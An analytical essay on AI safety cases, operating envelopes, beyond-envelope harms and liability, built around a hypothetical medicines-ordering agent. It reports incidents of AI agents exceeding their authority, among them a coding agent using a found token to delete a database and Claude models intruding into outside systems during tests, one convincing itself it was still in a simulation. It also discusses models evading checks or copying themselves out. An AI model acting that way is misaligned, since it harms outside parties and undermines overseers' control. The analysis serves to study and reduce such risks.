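The information needed to draw a map is scattered among many parties. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that each party in an AI supply chain can typically see and control only the parts it manages. They describe a company's mental health chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed" from an employee. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, another model writes a crisis response, and the company ends up with a formal report about someone who was having a stressful day. Each component may have done its job, and a test of any one of them could easily have missed the problem.

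In the medicines chain, the developer knows how the model behaves in tests, and the wholesaler knows the agent's permissions and its own customers. Only the pharmacies know whether they have a second supplier, and only the patients know how many tablets they have at home. They also differ in what they can do. The developer can change the model, the wholesaler can change the permissions, and a pharmacist can look for another supplier, but a patient can do little more than ask for help.

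Neumann and Singh call for audits that follow the interactions between components and between firms, partly by tracing the data that passes between them. They argue from earlier research and don't test such an audit. Tracing data would help with the chatbot, where every step leaves a record, but it would not reveal that a pharmacy has no second supplier, because no program in the chain contains that fact.

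Some parties may also prefer not to share what they know. A pharmacy that admits it has no other supplier gives its wholesaler a reason to raise prices. A trade association could collect pharmacies' answers and tell the wholesaler only how many patients depend on it for each medicine. That would be enough for the wholesaler to decide which orders a person should check and how much spare stock to keep.

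### An agent that chooses its tools as it works

Neumann and Singh expect agents to make supply chains more changeable, because an agent can search for a suitable service and build the chain "on-the-fly" for each task. A map drawn in advance may therefore seem pointless, since the next task may involve a different service, with different people depending on it.

But the operator doesn't need to predict the agent's steps if it knows every action they can lead to. Srivastava's framework requires an inventory of the actions a system can cause, with limits enforced outside the model. If the wholesaler's purchasing software accepts orders only to five approved manufacturers, the map needs entries for those five, however the agent chooses among them. The wholesaler would have to update the map only when the list or its customers' circumstances changed.

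This reply is convincing when permissions are narrow and the inventory is accurate. The PocketOS token could do more than its creator knew, so an operator needs to test what each credential can do instead of relying on its intended purpose. Permissions also don't limit what an agent can fail to do, which is why the first step includes listing what people rely on it to do. The dropped order would appear in that list, whichever tools the agent used.

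The reply is much weaker for an agent that can browse and post anywhere, as the cases of Scott Shambaugh and the chemistry wiki suggest. Agents can also get past their limits, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. For agents like these, the list of people who bear the consequences might have to include anyone with a website.

Such an entry is too vague for estimating losses or deciding whom to consult, but it can still help the operator decide which permissions to give the agent. An operator that cannot list who would bear the consequences of a failure can narrow the agent's permissions until it can. For example, the wholesaler could let its agent search the web for scarce medicines but have a staff member place the first order with any new seller.

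## Whether safety cases cover failure outside the operating envelope

An operator that narrows its agent's permissions also has less to prove when it says the agent is safe. A system's operating envelope is the set of tasks, permissions and conditions for which someone has judged it safe. For the medicines wholesaler, the envelope might be routine orders of tablets from five approved manufacturers, with a clerk on duty to check each order. If the agent fails when one of these conditions no longer holds, any resulting harm is a beyond-envelope consequence.

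A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its evidence comes from inside the operating envelope, so someone has to work out separately what happens to the 500 patients outside it.

### Design bases and driving domains

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of conditions and accidents that its engineers designed it to withstand without a serious release of radiation. These include a break in the largest cooling pipe. A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive, such as certain streets in dry weather.

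A highly automated car has to detect that it is leaving its operating domain and reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping somewhere safe. A reactor can't be made safe as easily, because its fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops, and somebody has to keep cooling it.

The wholesaler's agent is more like the reactor, because patients still need tablets after someone switches it off. A safe fallback would be a standing order that repeats last month's quantities until a clerk takes over.

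### Three ways to leave the envelope

An operator can take an agent out of its operating envelope by using it for a new task. Suppose the wholesaler tests its agent on orders for tablets, then lets it order vaccines, which spoil unless refrigerated. The agent might order the right quantity for delivery on a day when the warehouse is closed.

The environment can also change while the agent keeps doing the same job. If a manufacturer starts selling a medicine in packs of 14 tablets instead of 28, an agent that orders the usual number of packs will get half as many tablets.

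An agent can also exceed its authority, as when the coding agent at PocketOS used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The operator knows about a new use because the operator chose it. But the operator may hear about a changed environment only from a supplier or a pharmacy, and may discover that an agent has exceeded its authority only by reading the logs.

One departure from the operating envelope can lead to another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.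 According to Anthropic's account of one case, quoted in a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

### The cost of a short time outside

Even a system that rarely leaves its envelope can do most of its harm there. The expected loss has two parts:

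expected loss = P(inside) × E[loss | inside] + P(outside) × E[loss | outside]

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping the medicine in a normal month, and the clerk catches 95% of dropped orders. With £2,000,000 at stake, the patients' expected loss is £10 a month. Now suppose that in one month out of 100, a new order form confuses both the agent and the clerk. The chance of a dropped order rises to 1 in 100, the clerk catches none of them, and the expected loss for that month is £20,000.

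The average loss across all months is 0.99 × £10 + 0.01 × £20,000, or £209.90 a month. About 95% of that comes from the 1% of months outside the envelope. A safety case that covered only months inside the envelope could correctly give an average loss of £10.

The split also affects which precaution is worth most. Halving the loss in normal months would save the patients about £5 a month on average, while keeping enough spare stock to halve the loss outside the envelope would save £100.

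### How nuclear regulators came to plan beyond the design basis

Early reactor designers concentrated on a list of serious accidents and generally assumed that one safety component might fail during each. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators misled by their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Nothing on the designers' list matched this combination of faults and human mistakes.

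The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded partly by requiring, from 1980, emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant, including a way to warn residents quickly. In 1988 it required plants to be able to cope for a set period without mains or generator power, which their original design bases had not covered.

In March 2011 a tsunami more than twice as high as the designers had allowed for flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. It knocked out the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The following year the US regulator ordered every American plant to prepare for an external event beyond its design basis, and in 2019 it made the requirement a permanent rule.

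The 2012 order required plant operators to assume that every reactor on the site had lost all alternating-current power and access to its normal source of cooling water at the same time. Operators must then keep the fuel cool, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with help from elsewhere. They don't need to predict which flood or earthquake would cause these losses.

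The wholesaler can plan the same way. It can assume that its agent has dropped the medicine and the clerk hasn't noticed, then work out how the tablets would still reach the pharmacies.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The practice later spread to aviation, defence, healthcare and other fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the appeal of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics complained that firms could follow every design rule without examining whether the whole system was safe.

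A safety case starts from a claim, such as "no patient goes without this medicine because of the ordering agent". Smaller claims support it, for example that the agent rarely drops a medicine and that the clerk catches the gap when it does. The evidence for these smaller claims might include the wholesaler's results from 5,000 simulated orders and a record of how many planted gaps the clerk found. In the argument, the wholesaler explains why this evidence is enough, including why simulated orders resemble real ones.

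If the manufacturer changes its order form, the test results are still accurate but no longer support the claim. Buhl and colleagues therefore list scope as a component of every safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states the conditions under which the argument is valid.

Some engineers warn that safety cases can create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues describe the danger of "paper safety", where writing the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve whatever the firm has already built. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

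### When an argument needs an estimate of the harm

A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards will stop the harm, or that the harm would be tolerable if it happened. Only the last argument needs an estimate of who would lose what.

| Argument | The wholesaler's version | When the agent leaves its envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent cannot spend more than £20,000 on an order | Fails if the agent finds another way to pay |
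| Safeguards | The clerk catches dropped orders | Fails if the clerk is absent or misled |
| Tolerability | Pharmacies hold enough spare stock to last until someone corrects a dropped order | Still holds if the stock is there and the gap is no longer than expected |

An inability argument requires deciding which harms matter, but not calculating how bad they would be. It also works poorly for omissions, which a spending limit cannot prevent.

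British safety regulators use a tolerability standard called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when further reduction would cost grossly more than the improvement justifies. Suppose a check would prevent £200 of expected loss to patients each month. A cost of £300 might not count as grossly disproportionate, but £20,000 almost certainly would. The result depends on estimating the patients' loss and including it in the comparison.

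An estimate is also not enough to make a harm tolerable, because the people who would suffer it may never have agreed to the risk.

### The proposals of 2024

Researchers began adapting safety cases to the most capable AI models in 2024, and the early proposals focused on catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues defined these as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption to society. Another influential proposal that year, by Clymer and colleagues, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, as Feakins and colleagues recount.

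Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. It relied on an inability argument, supported by tests for dangerous capabilities. Its objective was to keep the annual chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The sketch also allowed for a year of expected improvement in the model's abilities and required a new safety case once the model passed that margin.

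This objective is only an illustration, but it shows what objectives of this type leave out. A model that caused an event every year that killed 900 people would meet it. The objective also treats an event with 1,000 deaths the same as one with a million, because it limits the chance of crossing a threshold and not how far the harm exceeds it. The margin for improvement is more useful for failures outside the envelope, since it lets the developer know when the argument will expire. But it doesn't help people who use the model, or who depend on someone who does, between then and the next safety case.

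Buhl and colleagues focused on catastrophes because the company safety frameworks they were building on already did. They wrote that safety cases could address other risks too.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system leaves service, whereas AI proposals mostly try to justify a release after training is complete. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests such as those for bird strikes are only part of the argument.

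Feakins and colleagues also object to defining a hazard by the size of the final disaster. They ask whether a model that may pursue a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides. Their definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a moderate harm still counts. In the medicines example, this would let a developer include a missed order without first showing that thousands of people might die.

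Some risk always remains after a developer has done what it can. Feakins and colleagues call for a record of this residual risk and of the "risk owner" who decides whether to accept it. In one of their examples, training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to help with weapons but more likely to flatter its users. The risk owner may then accept the extra flattery, but doesn't necessarily bear the consequences, because the users get the bad advice.

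The critique only partly addresses the people downstream. It gives regulators, users and developers as examples of who should decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but the patients are none of these. To reduce severity, it suggests restricting who can use a model and adding guardrails. Unlike spare stock, these measures mostly make a failure less likely rather than less severe. The paper's worked safety case also has avoiding "catastrophic impact" as its top-level goal, which keeps the focus that the paper questions.

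### PRAISE, BIG and how people share a risk

Other work from York deals more directly with who bears the risk. In 2023, Porter and colleagues proposed PRAISE, a reusable pattern for arguing that the use of an AI system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting. They illustrated it with an imaginary robot taxi service. The argument draws on four principles:

- beneficence, which requires that the system brings real benefits
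- non-maleficence, which requires that the remaining risk of harm is tolerable
- respect for human autonomy
- justice, which requires a fair distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and the respect for autonomy among everyone affected

A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. Under PRAISE, somebody has to defend the claimed distribution of risk with evidence. The wholesaler would have to list the patients as an affected group and justify their share of the risk, and a low failure rate alone would not be enough.

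The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025, places PRAISE, an ethical argument, at the top of a larger safety case. Technical arguments about the whole system and its machine-learning parts sit beneath it. SACE, the method for the whole system, includes a stage on operation outside the intended context, in which engineers show how the system would detect that it had left that context and what it would do next.

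Together, these methods address much of what matters when a failure outside the operating envelope affects people. PRAISE covers who is affected and whether the arrangement is fair to them, while SACE covers the moment when the system leaves the envelope. An analyst would still have to estimate what each group loses, and both methods are easier to apply to a taxi service in one city than to a model with millions of uses.

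### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic now publishes arguments about the risks of its own models. Its policy requires periodic risk reports, and the first, in February 2026, covered what Anthropic called "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model is working towards something unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trained it on.

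The most important of the misalignment section's eight claims is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine, without leaving evidence, the checks Anthropic relies on. The section also lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

The table sets this section against five questions about people outside the company. Page numbers refer to the August report.

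| Question | Answer for the misalignment section | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name who would bear the loss? | The eight routes name institutions, such as AI developers and governments, but no groups of people | 20 |
| Does it state what follows if the main claim is false? | Yes, for the argument: many other claims would fail too | 74 |
| Does it estimate severity outside the envelope? | In part: it rates the chance of limiting the harm from severe hidden misalignment, but not the size of that harm | 39, 63 |
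| Does it trace effects past the user? | In part: two routes lead into other organisations, and one claim covers all outside use of the models | 20, 62 |
| Are outsiders told and helped? | None of the eight claims concerns this | 25–65 |

Two outside readings help with the detail. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* goes through the claims in order, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* is a longer commentary.

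The report's core argument divides the risk from each type of misalignment into three factors: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of the harm that nobody prevents. The second factor is close to what a consequence analysis would estimate. The report rates the expected harm as low for misalignment that Anthropic has already seen. For severe misalignment that is widespread but undiscovered, the blog post marks this factor as "not mentioned". Anthropic argues instead that this case is very unlikely and that the company is somewhat likely to limit the harm. An estimate of the expected harm is therefore missing for the case where it would probably be largest.

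As thezvi notes, the report acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. This matters for the arithmetic because the factors would rise together from a common cause. If models could hide what they do, misalignment would be both more likely to exist and harder to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that Claim 1 is true. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of severe misalignment, and 20% of the resulting harm gets through. If it is false, the chance of severe misalignment is 20%, and 90% of the harm gets through.

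| | Chance of severe misalignment | Share of harm that gets through | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 true (95%) | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Claim 1 false (5%) | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Average of each column | 1.95% | 23.5% | 1.09% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.46%, less than half the correct figure of 1.09%. More than four fifths of that 1.09% comes from the 5% chance that the main claim is wrong. An assessor can avoid this error by analysing that case separately, as nuclear operators do when they assume the power has failed.

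Anthropic expects outside use of its models to be less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use because, according to the blog post, outside use is probably smaller in volume and more cautious. That may be right for a plot to sabotage safety research. But outside use matters more for ordinary losses, because most of the affected people are outside Anthropic. For example, the agent that deleted the PocketOS database was running an Anthropic model for a customer.

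The section would not cover most such losses in any case because, according to thezvi, it explicitly excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes". The dropped medicine order is an honest mistake, so the section would not cover it, however many patients it affected. thezvi objects that the events leading to the Hugging Face intrusion involved much incidental harm, which a threat model focused on intentional harm can miss.

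### What happened when Anthropic's assumptions failed

According to its September assessment, Anthropic notified all the affected parties in its four cybersecurity incidents. But it discovered the failures late, as OpenAI had with the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not find the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. To check for others, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and it found nothing else as serious.

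Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes the company's new precautions. By default, cybersecurity tests must run without internet access, and someone must verify this before each test begins. Where a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with its outside evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. Like a car's safe stop, this is a plan for the edge of the operating envelope. It protects outsiders by shortening the failure but doesn't cover what Anthropic would do for those already harmed.

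A safeguards argument can also fail because the safeguard is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for about eleven months until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Evidence that the filters work well can't be used to assess the risk from those unfiltered conversations. To judge that risk, Anthropic would need to know who the contractors were, what they had asked for and what harm could have followed.

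Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This suggests that evidence from outside the operating envelope informs the overall judgement, though the rating doesn't show who would be affected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without wider access to its records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agrees that the catastrophic risk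 was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer and a well-informed outsider can therefore disagree about whether a system is still inside its envelope, which is another reason to plan for both cases.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

The companies' general frameworks determine which harms their reports need to cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no number. Anthropic adds that its usage rules and its research on social effects deal with other concerns, so a harm's absence from the risk report doesn't mean the company ignores it.

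The same policy includes a test of whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. This is a tolerability argument that compares total benefits with total risks. Like Hansson's polluting factory, a model could pass this test even if the people who bore the risk received little of the benefit.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI would closely track a risk only if its harm would also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss spread over many small firms would fail more than one of these criteria. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind also planned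 to inform governments if a model posed a serious uncontrolled risk to public safety, but made no similar commitment to inform the people harmed by a particular failure. These are general rules, so they don't show how well either company argued that any particular model was safe.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

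SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
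- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Anthropic writes that it handles the law's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents, so its own looser definition doesn't replace them.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. Suppose again that 1,000 wholesalers use ordering agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a month of dropping the medicine. On average, the agents would drop it 12 times in ten years, affecting 6,000 patients. If 1% of those patients became seriously ill, 60 people would be harmed in total, more than the law's figure of 50, but only about five in each incident.

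Even a shared flaw that made all 1,000 agents fail at once might not qualify. It could seriously injure far more than 50 people, but forgetting an order is not an attack, a listed crime or an escape from control. The CrowdStrike outage would have faced the same obstacle if an AI model had written the faulty update by mistake.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Some incidents qualify at a lower threshold, such as a loss of control over a model that causes a single death or injury. The law doesn't give the injured person a right to receive the report.

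The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks. They must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to harm that can spread at scale along the value chain, which describes the shared ordering flaw fairly well.

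The code has no death threshold like California's. Signatories must report serious incidents to the authorities even if only one person dies, and the report must describe the harm and the group affected. This requirement comes closest to identifying who bears the consequences, although the report comes after the incident. A developer would also have to learn that its model played a part, and a pharmacist who has run out of stock has no reason to contact the developer.

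### Why a safety case has to stop somewhere

A developer could fairly reply that no safety case can cover everything. A claim that a system is safe in all conditions would be impossible to support, and trying to cover them all would make the serious dangers harder to find among the minor ones. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The York researchers also accept limits, since the definition of a safety case they use refers to a given application in a given operating environment. A model developer also has no way of knowing that ten pharmacies depend on one wholesaler.

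This is a good reason to limit what the developer claims to have shown, but a weaker reason to have no plan for failures beyond that limit. After Fukushima, nuclear regulators kept the design basis and also required plants to prepare for losing power and cooling in events beyond it. They didn't require plants to prove that they would be safe in every flood.

The developer and the operator could each contribute what they know to the safety case. The developer can list the conditions its argument depends on and describe what the model might do if those conditions failed. Only the operator can find out who would be harmed, but the 2024 proposals leave the operator out. Buhl and colleagues focus on companies that train complete frontier models and exclude firms that build products on top of them.

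Even for a general-purpose agent that might affect anyone with a website, the developer can decide in advance how to detect an intrusion, whom to contact and what help to offer.

With modest extra work, the wholesaler could add a page to its safety case that assumes the agent has dropped the medicine and the clerk has missed it. The page would list the ten pharmacies, how many days their spare stock would last, who would phone them, and when they were last called to check for second suppliers.

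## How liability and insurance move the loss

A wholesaler with a good plan for dropped orders may still fail to get tablets to a patient in time. If the patient falls ill, they bear the loss first, but a court or an insurance policy may later move it to the wholesaler, its software supplier or an insurer. The loss stays with whoever holds it once they have no valid claim against anyone who can pay.

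### One patient's loss

Suppose the wholesaler's agent drops the order, and one of the 500 patients spends a month in hospital. The illness costs the patient £40,000, counting lost wages, care and an amount for pain. The patient sues the wholesaler and wins. The wholesaler pays the first £5,000 and its insurer pays the rest. Through a process called subrogation, the insurer then takes over the wholesaler's claim against the software firm that supplied the agent. The supply contract limits that claim to one year's fees, or £12,000, so the insurer loses £23,000.

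| What happens | Patient | Wholesaler | Insurer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient wins and the policy covers the claim | £0 | £5,000 | £23,000 | £12,000 |
| The patient wins but the policy excludes AI | £0 | £28,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| The same, but the wholesaler is bankrupt | Most of the £40,000 | Whatever it has left | £0 | Up to £12,000 |
| The patient cannot prove the case | £40,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

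Even in the first row, the patient may end up paying a little, because the insurer can raise its premiums and the wholesaler can raise its prices.

### Contracts and liability caps

A contract gives each party a claim if the other breaks it. If the wholesaler had promised its pharmacies regular deliveries, the ten that ran out could each claim the £500 they lost in sales. The patients have no contract with the wholesaler, so they would need another legal ground for a claim.

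Businesses often cap what they can owe each other, for example at a year's fees, and may also exclude "consequential" losses, which are roughly the knock-on effects of a broken promise. A firm that charges £12,000 a year for software could not accept unlimited claims from every customer without charging far more. But a cap set at a year's fees depends on the software's price, not the harm it can do. The conditional consequence of the dropped order is £2,000,000, more than 160 times the £12,000 cap.

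The cap binds only the firms that agreed to it. If a patient could show that the software firm's own carelessness caused the illness, the patient could claim the whole £40,000 from that firm. In England, a business also cannot use a contract or notice to limit its liability for negligently causing death or injury.

A cap can still hurt patients indirectly. If 100 of them won £40,000 each, the wholesaler would owe £4 million and could pass on only £12,000 of it. Without insurance, it might go bankrupt before paying them all.

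### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the wholesaler owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the illness. The duty would be fairly easy to establish if the agent had ordered tablets of the wrong strength and the patient had taken them. Courts are more reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to provide something. EU medicines law requires wholesalers to maintain supplies within the limits of their responsibilities, which would help the patient's argument but not settle it.

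The wholesaler could not blame the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also argues that an operator can't defend itself by saying that agents are unpredictable. The legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have shown that agents take unauthorised and irreversible actions. This argument is convincing for deleted databases, of which there are now many examples, but less so for a kind of harm that no agent has yet caused.

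A consequence map could help the patient's legal claim, because a wholesaler that had listed the ten dependent pharmacies would struggle to argue that the shortage was unforeseeable. This gives firms a reason not to draw one. But courts also consider what a careful firm would have found out, so a wholesaler that never phoned its pharmacies could still be liable.

To decide whether a firm was careless, courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a firm is careless if it skips a precaution and:

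B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. For the clerk's check, B is £100 a month and P × L is £200, so skipping it would be careless.

The threat of a lawsuit can make the wholesaler count losses that it would otherwise ignore. The check saves the wholesaler only £1 a month of its own expected losses. If patients successfully claimed a share *s* of their losses from the wholesaler, the check would be worth buying when 1 + 200*s* is more than 100, or when *s* is above 49.5%. If most patients never sue, or sue and lose, the wholesaler still has no financial reason to pay the clerk.

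### Losses that are only financial

In England and most of the United States, someone who suffers a purely financial loss usually cannot recover it by suing for negligence. The best-known American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1927. A dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and a firm that had chartered the ship but didn't own it lost the use of it for two weeks. The court held that damaging one person's property doesn't make the wrongdoer liable to everybody who has a contract with that person.

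The English case of *Spartan Steel* (1973) shows how finely courts can divide a loss. Workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the £1,767 of profit it lost on four more batches it had no power to melt.

The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for about four months, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sought to sue on behalf of every firm within five miles. The court rejected the claim, partly because it could find no principled way to limit who could recover. A firm six miles away might have lost just as much, and so might a supplier of the firms nearby.

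| Who | Loss from the dropped order | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who falls ill | £40,000, including wages | Can claim the wages too, because they follow from an injury |
| Patient who stays well | £60 in taxi fares to find tablets elsewhere | Probably cannot claim |
| Pharmacy | £500 in lost sales | Can claim from the wholesaler under their contract, but probably not from the software firm |
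| Sick patient's employer | A cancelled order | Probably cannot claim |

There are exceptions, mainly where the parties had a special relationship. In 1979, the California court let an airport restaurant sue a builder for business it lost because the builder took too long to renovate its premises. The airport's owner had hired the builder, but the builder knew which business it was affecting, whereas the software firm in the example has probably never heard of the ten pharmacies.

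The rule prevents limitless claims and also avoids counting some losses that are really transfers. When one pharmacy loses a sale to another, society loses much less than the first pharmacy does. But someone else's gain didn't help a renter who arrived to find no booking after the PocketOS deletion. Most of the losses in models of firm networks are also lost sales, so the law would leave them with the firm that suffered them unless that firm had a contract with the one that failed.

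### The CrowdStrike suits

The litigation over the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage involves several of these rules. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the companies' June 2022 contract limits liability and excludes consequential damages.

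Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, and in May 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. The gross negligence claim survived because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, Gizmodo reports. Delta can also pursue a computer trespass claim, based on CrowdStrike's alleged promise not to install an unauthorised "back door". These claims matter because courts often refuse to apply a contractual cap on liability to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

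CrowdStrike argues that Georgia's economic loss rule prevents Delta from recovering such losses outside the contract. Applied this way, the rule would limit a customer to the terms of its contract, whereas in *Robins* it barred a claim by a firm that had no contract with the dry dock. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its quarterly report in June 2026.

The passengers have done worse. They sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) lists new flights, hotel rooms, medication and missed work among their costs. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. It held that the Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 law that overrides state laws relating to airline services, also blocks these claims against an airline's software supplier. The Fifth Circuit appeals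 court upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). In June, the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

The passengers lost under a statute about airlines, not because their losses were purely financial. Some of them also alleged physical injuries. The ruling therefore would not stop a patient from suing over an operation that the same update had postponed. View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers* argues that the court probably read the statute correctly, but questions whether it makes sense that Delta can sue when its passengers can't. Passengers may have a better claim against Delta itself. According to 2LT, another judge let a class action continue in which passengers say the airline wrongly refused full refunds.

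CrowdStrike's outage-related expenses, after insurance, have come to about $196 million. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* reports $60.1 million for the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million for the next, and the June report adds $18.1 million for the following quarter. The total is less than 4% of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated Fortune 500 companies had lost, and much of it went on lawyers and other professional services. CrowdStrike also gave customers separate "commitment packages". It describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurers are covering all of them.

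Victims' own insurance may pay sooner, but this can also lead to a dispute. United Airlines is in court with a cyber insurer that says it owes nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a Texas court sided with Southwest Airlines in January 2026 in an insurance case about an earlier computer failure. The policy in that case covers the cost of rerouting passengers. Such a policy can also help the passengers, who aren't party to it, because an airline is more willing to rebook them if an insurer will pay.

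### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some injured people to claim for defective software. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a state misses that deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a claimant cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

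Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product even if customers use it only over the internet. It is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. As Blycha and colleagues note, a court must consider foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

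Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and they need not have bought or used the product. They can claim for:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless they use it for work

A claimant can seek compensation from the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. If several firms are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. No firm can exclude or limit this liability by contract.

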